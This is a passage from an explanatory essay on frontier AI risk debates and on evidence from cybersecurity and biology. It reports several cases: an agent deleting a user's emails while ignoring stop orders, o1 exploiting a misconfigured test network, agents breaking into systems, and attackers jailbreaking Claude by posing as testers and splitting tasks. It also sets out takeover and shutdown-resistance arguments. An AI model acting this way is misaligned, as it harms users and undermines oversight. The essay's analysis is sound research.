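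Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have answered this at length. Their list of main essays in *At a glance* runs to August 2026 and has no title about the break-in. Their August essay is about whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. According to its title, agents can't do this yet. That matters because in 2025 they acknowledged that their whole thesis would be more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In his keynote, Narayanan treats such a breakthrough as possible but denies that it would automatically produce superintelligence. A system that designs better versions of itself would still have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

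*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, addresses deliberate misuse and argues against non-proliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Nuclear non-proliferation has a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, while AI has nothing equivalent, and open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. To stop the spread, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. If somebody then found a cheap way to train strong models, society would be unprepared.

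They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments would help hospitals, schools and power companies find and fix their vulnerabilities to cyberattacks. Governments would also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, since a biological attacker needs far more than information. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI.

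Narayanan and Kapoor warn that emergency powers need strong justification. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoer and bypasses normal government. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 a month later did all three, and its quick reversal supports their warning. They object less to voluntary testing before release, because it could give defenders time to prepare.

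The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic case but not their case on safety. They were replying to his essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). By their account, he thinks AI is not a normal technology because its new abilities surprise even its developers. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment.

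The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor builds on their own concession that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A hospital that wants to defend itself has to go through that process. If organisations take years to change how they work and open-weight models catch up in months, attackers may get new abilities well before most defenders can use them. The case for resilience therefore depends on whether weakly defended organisations can improve quickly enough. Narayanan and Kapoor don't take this for granted, and they say the federal government has a poor record at this kind of work.

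### Doubts about the technology itself

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models can't lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video, and use that to plan. He thinks fears of superintelligence are premature because nobody has a design for it, and that engineers will build in safety as they develop it, just as they did with jet engines.

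One of his arguments is mathematical. A language model writes one token at a time, so suppose that each token has a small probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course. The probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts.

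The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and permanent, which fits recent models badly. Models trained on checkable answers often notice a mistake and go back. They now solve hard mathematical problems with reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens, which would be almost impossible if the formula described them. These results don't settle LeCun's broader doubt, because a model can do well at mathematics and still understand little about the physical world.

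Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that language models handle problems that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on others. He emphasized an experiment that Apple researchers published in June 2025. They gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ten discs take at least 1,023 moves. The models solved small versions but failed almost completely by about ten discs, even when the researchers gave them a method for solving the puzzle.

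Critics replied that some of the models ran out of room to write down every move, and that a few of the study's other puzzles had no solution. The models are also old now. The experiment still illustrates Marcus's point that a system can describe a rule correctly and then fail to follow it.

Marcus only partly fits this camp, because he doubts the models' intelligence but doesn't think they are safe. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems, and he asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The two positions are consistent because a model can do harm without being intelligent. Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make AI agents behave as intended, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk and ignore repeated instructions to stop. The AI researcher David Krueger described this in Fortune (2026) as part of a pattern of rogue AI, but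 a stupid mistake could equally explain the loss.

The technical doubts are therefore reason to worry less about catastrophe only if a catastrophe would require the abilities that models lack. That is plausible for a takeover by machines, but much less so for a cyberattack, where an attacker can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once.

### The case for open models

Advocates of open-weight models complain instead that fear of catastrophe favours secrecy. During the Bletchley summit, Mozilla published a statement, which LeCun signed, arguing that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can find faults in the models and compete with the companies that control them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defending against a superintelligence seems to call for central control of AI, while defending against misuse by people calls for preventing that control from being concentrated. A government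 that prepares for the wrong danger could therefore make the other one worse.

The main objection to releasing open-weight models is that nobody can recall them after publication. Advocates reply that these models should be compared with what a criminal could already do using a search engine or existing software. Their case depends on open models adding little to this, or helping defenders at least as much as attackers. That case would be harder to make for a model that helped someone with a biological weapon than for one that finds software flaws, because software companies can send out a repair overnight, but nobody can improve human immunity that quickly.

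### Who the word "frontier" leaves out

In October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, about the Bletchley summit. The Trades Union Congress and two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, organised the letter. The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI by focusing on remote dangers from "frontier" systems. Their examples of harm included people being fired by an algorithm and lenders profiling applicants by identity or postcode.

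In *The harms of terminology* (2024), Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh argued that people should reject the term "frontier AI" because it has colonial associations, presents companies as explorers of new territory, and directs attention to hypothetical dangers. The term flatters the companies, which chose to build particular products using other people's writing and pictures. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, make a similar complaint about writers who treat artificial general intelligence less as a technology than as a philosopher's stone.

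A vaguer word would also cause problems. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that the choice of terms can strongly affect policy agendas and how well laws work. The post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* says "frontier AI" is useful when a policy concerns the most advanced models of the moment, but warns against limiting AI governance to those models.

The Consumer Federation of America (2025) objects to broad labels in general and argues that lawmakers should match each rule to a clearly described harm, because a chatbot for children and an algorithm that sets prices need different rules. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, goes further and criticises the idea of risk. She argues that when nobody can calculate how likely or how bad an outcome is, calling it a risk makes a guess look like a measurement. Whoever defines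 the risks also decides whose interests count, and marginalised groups rarely get to define them.

Scale can make ordinary harms large. A commentator for O'Reilly dismisses apocalyptic dangers as closer to science fiction but worries about AI's effect on hiring. Where a person at a company once had to reject qualified women and minority applicants one at a time, an automated system can reject thousands at once. Such harms almost never meet the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk.

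A government can address both kinds of harm. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring, regulates AI in hiring, and also puts duties on the most capable general-purpose models. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments don't count against laws on present harms.

The objection is strongest if attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to everything else. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 with survey experiments on about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislatures, which have time for only a few bills a year and hear from far more AI companies than rejected job applicants.

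### "If anyone builds it, everyone dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the governments and developers are far too optimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone. They use "superintelligence" to mean an AI better than any person at almost every mental task. They don't claim that the models of 2025 could do this.

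They first claim that machines can far surpass people. Humans dominate other animals because they are better at predicting and steering events, and there is no reason to think the human brain is the limit. Chips also work millions of times faster than neurons. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree because they think human ability comes largely from tools, which will include AI. They predict that AI won't meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting elections, or trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

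Developers also train these systems without designing their goals, and nobody can determine a model's goals from its parameters. Few researchers dispute this, although some expect to get better at interpreting the parameters.

The next premise is that training for success produces systems that behave as if they want things, because a system that works around obstacles succeeds more often. The book gives an example from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model. The model had to break into a server and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the server had failed to start. The model found a badly configured program on the testers' own network, used it to start a new copy of the server, and had that copy return the text. The July attack was similar, but it was larger and had real victims. Soares called it "GPT's first felony" in DT Next's *Loss of control*. The attack is good evidence that models will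 cross boundaries to reach a goal, but weaker evidence that they form goals of their own, because the agents were still pursuing a task that people had set.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence would not want what its developers intended. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting sweet food and sex. They now satisfy those wants with calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Nobody could have seen the mismatch until people had options that their ancestors lacked. Likewise, a model could behave well throughout training and still want something strange once it became powerful enough to get it.

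The analogy is suggestive, but evolution had no foresight and could not examine a person and correct them. Developers can, if imperfectly, test a model's behaviour, retrain it and inspect its internal workings. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers can correct only the faults they detect, and that a sufficiently clever AI would behave well when it was being tested.

If an AI's goals did differ from people's, people would be in its way even if it hated no one, because it could use their land, energy and materials for something else, and because they might build a rival to it. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose that conflict, much as soldiers who had never seen guns would lose to an army that had them. Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that factories and experiments in the physical world take time. Soares thinks an AI could get people to help. He told a columnist in The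 Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that future systems might grab energy or computing power, or recruit humans who trust them, though "we're not there yet".

Finally, developers would have only one chance. They can practise on systems too weak to take over, but the first one strong enough to do so would be a new test, and nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. The book compares this with space probes, which engineers can't repair after launch.

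An argument with this many steps can be weak overall even if each step is likely. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Yudkowsky has long warned against such calculations, because people tend to set each number too low and overlook other possible routes to the same result. A 33% chance is far from the certainty in the book's title, but it is still much higher than any risk society accepts from other technologies.

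The best reply disputes the claim that developers get only one chance. If abilities grow gradually, developers will see smaller failures first, and what they learn from them may carry over to stronger systems. The case that the danger is too great to accept depends entirely on the factual claim that these lessons won't carry over, because good behaviour in an AI that people can still switch off reveals little about one that they can't. Nobody can test that claim directly without building an AI that people can't switch off.

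Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the development of more capable AI. They would require monitoring of any group with more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and they accept that states might have to bomb an illegal data centre. Soares told the same columnist that alignment is an engineering problem that people can solve, but that it will take time, so he doesn't oppose the technology forever.

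Some developers sympathise with this view. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in May that slowing down would probably be good if the world could do it elegantly, but that no coordinated global slowdown exists (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*). His reply addresses whether a slowdown is possible and does not show that building superintelligence would be safe.

### The 2025 statement and Stuart Russell

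In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a much shorter statement. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon.

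People can sign the statement without believing that everyone would die, as long as they think the danger is serious and the companies haven't shown otherwise. They can also keep using today's models. But the statement doesn't explain how scientists would reach a consensus about the safety of something that nobody may build, or at what point a better chatbot becomes a forbidden superintelligence. The demand depends on regulators being able to recognise that point before a developer passes it.

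Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed the statement and described it as a call for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. He thinks the danger comes from engineers giving machines fixed objectives. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a capable enough machine will sacrifice that thing. It will also resist being switched off, because it can't reach its objective while off.

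He proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those are. With three colleagues, he showed how uncertainty could help in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Let U be the action's value to the person, and suppose that the person allows it only when U is positive. Then:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

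The left side is the average result of letting the person decide, and the right side is the better of acting and switching off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6. Acting gives 2 on average and switching off gives 0, but deferring gives 5, because the person blocks the action when it would be worth −6. This gives the robot a reason not to disable its off switch. The reason disappears if the robot becomes certain that the action is good, and if the person often makes mistakes, the robot may do better by ignoring them.

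Nobody builds frontier models this way. Russell wants regulators to require developers to show that their systems won't cross certain lines, as nuclear plant operators must show that a meltdown is very unlikely. In 2023 he told the Senate that an AI that broke into other computer systems or copied itself should trigger a kill switch. By that standard, OpenAI's agents crossed a line in July.

Developers can reply that no one knows how to give such guarantees for a neural network, so requiring them would amount to a ban with no end date. Russell's position is most attractive if people can find, within a reasonable time, a design that meets the standard. Even if they can't, he would rather not build the system than build one with an unknown chance of disaster.

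### Could narrow AI give us most of the benefits?

People would give up much less under a ban on superintelligence if other AI could supply what they want from it. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. AlphaFold, for example, is extremely capable but neither general nor autonomous. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that he might exempt AI trained only on biology and not on internet text, but would drop the exemption if it complicated a ban.

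Some people with no interest in a ban also support smaller systems. Ravindran and colleagues recommend that India's public services first ask whether they need AI, then choose the smallest model that does the job. The researchers cite cost, energy and independence from foreign suppliers.

The developers' best answer is that research isn't made up of separate narrow tasks. A scientist reads papers, forms a hypothesis, writes code and interprets a surprising result, and a general model can help with all of it. Narrow systems have also succeeded mostly where good data already existed. AlphaFold, for example, learned from protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades. The proposal therefore depends on the claim that the most valuable problems can be broken into pieces that narrow tools can handle.

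### Where they part

The disagreements come down to a few questions, on which even people in the same camp can differ.

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Yudkowsky and Soares | Leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers separate harmful skills from useful ones? | Hardly, so protect the targets | Not in a superintelligence | Partly, with safeguards and restricted access |
| How much do models add to what people can already do? | Less than tests suggest, and defenders gain too | A superintelligence would need no human attacker | Enough that the strongest models need special safeguards |
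| Can anyone foresee the danger? | Not reliably, but society can adapt as it appears | Not in the detail needed to prevent it | Well enough, with testing and warning levels |
| Do the benefits need the frontier? | They depend more on adoption | Not at the price of superintelligence | Yes, for the largest and fastest gains |
| How should people weigh benefit against risk? | Avoid costly restrictions based on speculative harm | No benefit makes up for extinction | Accept some risk, and slow down when it grows |

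Evidence can narrow the first four disagreements. The fifth is partly about values, because people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how much danger to accept in exchange for a cure, and about who has the right to accept it on everyone else's behalf.

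## Does the same skill attack and defend? Evidence from computer security

Computer security is the easiest field in which to test whether developers can separate harmful skills from useful ones, because researchers can try an attack on a copy of a program and see whether it works.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do something its owner never intended. For example, a photo viewer might not check the size stated in a picture file, and a file that states the wrong size could crash the viewer or let an attacker take it over. Someone who wants to repair the mistake and someone who wants to use it both have to read the code, suspect a problem and run a test to confirm it. Their work differs only after that, when the defender writes a patch and the attacker writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

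Even patches and exploits serve both sides to some extent. A working exploit proves to a busy programmer that a bug report is real and urgent. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone slow to install it may be in more danger than before.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026, the useful skill of finding software flaws still looked separable from the harmful skill of exploiting them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. But when Anthropic had the model try to turn Firefox flaws into working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

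The difference lasted about one more month. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits when the company repeated the Firefox experiment. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw was 27 years old and in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning.

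A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen findings besides the old flaw.

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to do this. It says the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone, which also made the model better at patching. Outsiders can't check this account, but it is plausible. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting code to behave in a specified way, and an exploit is code that makes another program behave in a specified way. If the account is right, a developer that trains a model to be a much better programmer should expect it to become a much better attacker too.

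Feedback from a small outside group with early access persuaded Anthropic to limit the launch rather than release the model generally, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but fuzzing is now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues are less confident about the transition, when attackers could have the advantage if developers release such models carelessly.

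Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that about 150 more, in over 15 countries, joined later.

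### Finding flaws and repairing them

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's published figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

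| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number reported and still unpatched tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of that increase is only apparent, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, but much of it is due to a shortage of people to fix the flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, maintainers were already struggling with poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

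Repairs went faster when companies fixed their own code. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Models can evidently help write patches, but the open-source projects lack someone with the time to check a patch and the authority to release it.

The number of serious flaws is also less certain than Anthropic's announcements suggest. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by November, but nearly two-thirds of the reports went directly to maintainers without that check. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings in Anthropic's public ledger in September. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers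 rated 51.3% that way.

In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. The maintainers' view probably deserves more weight, because they know whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in practice.

Garrity, whose employer sells information about vulnerabilities, also found that the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws when the dashboard showed 421. The security writer Bruce Schneier had earlier complained that the data looked "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Maintainers have patched hundreds of the flaws, so the findings aren't imaginary, but these doubts are a good reason to judge the project more by how many flaws are patched than by how many are found.

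### A simulated company network

An attacker with one exploit still has to do many other things, such as finding valuable computers and moving between them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether AI models can do this in a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

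Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. An early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. The version that Glasswing's partners received succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

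These tests are easier than a real attack on a well-run company. No defenders were watching the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Even this limited conclusion is worrying, because many real organisations are small and weakly defended.

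AISI also measures time horizons on shorter security tasks, as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, but it is unclear by how much, because the set had only six tasks of eight hours or longer and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

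### Was Mythos exceptional?

Sceptics complained that Mythos Preview merely continued a trend and that cheaper models could already find the same flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined both complaints and found that whether they hold depends on the skill in question.

Mythos Preview was well ahead on exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend. Some people who saw no difference between the two models had looked at results from the early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

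A harder test, ExploitBench, asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported that Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases, while none of the other models did so even once in the same setup. The whole team works for Anthropic, but the university researchers who built the test verified the results.

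The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. AISLE, a security startup, reported that small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. But AISLE had shown the models the relevant code, which makes a flaw much easier to spot than when searching an entire codebase. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos Preview. Only one described a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier AI tools had.

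*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post by a penetration tester (someone companies hire to attack their systems), calls the curl result real but not decisive, because Firefox showed the opposite pattern. The two results are compatible, since curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners and there may have been little left to find.

The long lists of flaws may also be explained by spending. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. Epoch AI thinks the model's clearest advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms, partly because it can write an exploit to check whether a flaw is real. Removing the more dangerous skill, writing exploits, would therefore make the safer one, finding flaws, less useful.

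A 7-month lead also matters less in a field that moves this fast. By September, OpenAI had reported a perfect score on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra.

### GPT-6 Astra and access by user

On 1 September, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" in cybersecurity under its safety framework. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working exploits. Because Astra might have seen ExploitBench's answers in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer flaws. During that test, it found and used two more that nobody had known about. OpenAI did this assessment itself, but it had no commercial reason to give its new model a rating that would delay it and restrict its sale.

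OpenAI then limited access to the model's full abilities. A small group of testers could use them first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. The public version refuses advanced security work. When OpenAI tested whether the model could be tricked into helping with forbidden cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts, against 59% for its predecessor. Separate classifiers and monitoring are meant to catch some of the attempts that Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI also expected these safeguards to interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

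Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models. Less than three weeks later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and said the new cyber safeguards were "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. The government suspended access within days, partly over a jailbreak. Since October, Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of access, depending on their work.

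Both companies have more or less given up on separating the skills inside the model, and try to separate the users instead. This can work if a company can tell who its users are and keeps the parameters secret. A thief who copied the parameters would get the restricted abilities along with the public ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company encrypts saved copies of Astra, and this risk helps explain why.

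### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case of misuse shows how hard it is to tell attackers from legitimate users. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

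The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing its client's defences. They also divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Since real security firms send similar requests, a filter that checks each request separately would have little basis for distinguishing the attack from legitimate testing.

The campaign relied largely on ordinary hacking tools, so Claude probably helped the attackers mainly by saving time and labour rather than by making new kinds of attack possible. It sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. Anthropic noticed the campaign because it ran Claude on its own servers, and it then closed the accounts and warned the victims. The developer of an open-weight model could not have done any of this. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic published too little technical evidence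 for others to verify its claims or look for similar attacks.

It is harder to say whether attacks have increased since Mythos Preview. Some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 came out without causing a catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most extreme predictions, but the quiet period was short, and spies try to avoid detection, so some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

Defensive activity has clearly changed. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 well-known organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April, and 262% more in May. The increase coincided with an organised search by defenders, so it is mostly a sign of flaws on their way to being fixed rather than flaws that attackers found first.

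### Who gains more?

Defenders have some advantages. They own the source code, which attackers often lack. They can scan a program before anyone installs it, and under Glasswing they had the strongest model before most attackers did. The Firefox results show how much a well-staffed team can do with these advantages.

The familiar argument for attackers is that they need only one flaw. Suppose that a program has r unrepaired flaws, and that an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is:

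1 − 0.9ʳ

Defenders can repair most of the flaws and still gain little protection. With 100 flaws, the attacker is practically certain to succeed. If the defenders repair 90, the attacker still has a 65% chance, which drops to 10% only when a single flaw is left.

The formula assumes that the attacker and the defender find flaws independently. If both use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who goes first will already have repaired them. This is the best argument for letting defenders go first, because a head start helps most against an attacker with the same tools.

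The repairs still have to reach people's computers. Mythos Preview can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Many organisations take weeks to install an update because they first test that it won't break anything, and some old equipment never gets one. Faster discovery by defenders could make both less safe for a while, because each new patch also reveals a flaw to attackers.

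Attackers have the opposite problem once they are inside a network, because one mistake can expose them. Suppose that a defender has a 5% chance of noticing each step of a 32-step attack. The chance of finishing unnoticed is:

0.95³² ≈ 19%

A company that notices even a small share of suspicious activity can therefore stop most long attacks, including those that begin with a flaw nobody knew about. AISI's simulations left out this part of defence, so they can't show how much it would help against a model. AISI plans to add active defenders to its tests, and those results should be more informative about large companies than anything published so far.

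The evidence so far suggests that defenders have the advantage when they have staff, their own code and someone watching the network, while attackers have it against volunteer projects and organisations that update their software slowly. A better model probably increases both advantages.

### How much time does restricted access buy?

Restricting a model helps only until attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, and the six-month mark passed in late November. Open-weight models are already good at some of the easier work. Anthropic reported that in June Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5. Finding those flaws doesn't mean it could match Mythos Preview at developing exploits, and restrictions probably still limit attackers' access to that more dangerous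 skill.

Whether 6 to 12 months is enough depends on how fast people make repairs. Between 22 May and 2 November, open-source maintainers patched 532 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, or about 99 a month. At that pace, the 4,458 reported flaws still open would take:

4,458 ÷ 99 ≈ 45 months

At that pace, clearing the list would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic never reported another flaw. The estimate is rough, because many of these flaws are minor, some reports are wrong and the pace may increase. But the pace would have to be nearly four times as fast to clear the list within a year.

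Restriction also hurts defenders outside the programme. A volunteer maintainer or a small hospital's IT department may wait months for a tool that a large bank already has, although the bank could more easily do without it. Admitting more users helps these defenders, but it also gives impostors more chances to gain access.

A head start is still worth having. The large companies in Glasswing write much of the software that everyone else uses, and once they repair a flaw, a later open-weight model can't exploit it on an updated computer. For open-source projects, the head start will be largely wasted unless someone pays for the repairs. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will move its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. At launch, it had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, which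 looks like the wrong balance when there are more flaws than people to repair them.

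## How much do models add? Evidence from biology

Many people expect frontier AI to bring its greatest benefits in biology, and also fear its worst misuse there. Researchers can safely rehearse a cyberattack, but they cannot ethically test whether a model would help someone start an epidemic. They rely instead on written questions, planning exercises and laboratory work with harmless organisms, which have produced very different results.

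### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the internet, books and colleagues. A model that recites a textbook chapter on viruses adds almost nothing, because anyone can read the textbook. The extra danger that a model creates is its marginal risk, which depends on more than uplift:

extra attacks per year = people who try × (chance of success with a model − chance without)

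Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year tried to cause an epidemic, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. An attempt would succeed about once a century. If models made success five times as likely, an attempt would succeed about every 20 years. The real numbers are very uncertain. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, there have been fewer than a couple of dozen recorded biological attacks, so it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge has prevented more. Lack of motive may matter more, since American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year and attacks remain extremely rare.

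### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on uplift in a real laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

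Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that is used in gene therapy and is not known to cause disease. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scorers didn't know which participants had used AI.

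The main test was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore most likely, but the data also fit a slightly lower chance of success or one more than twice as high.

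### What a result this small can rule out

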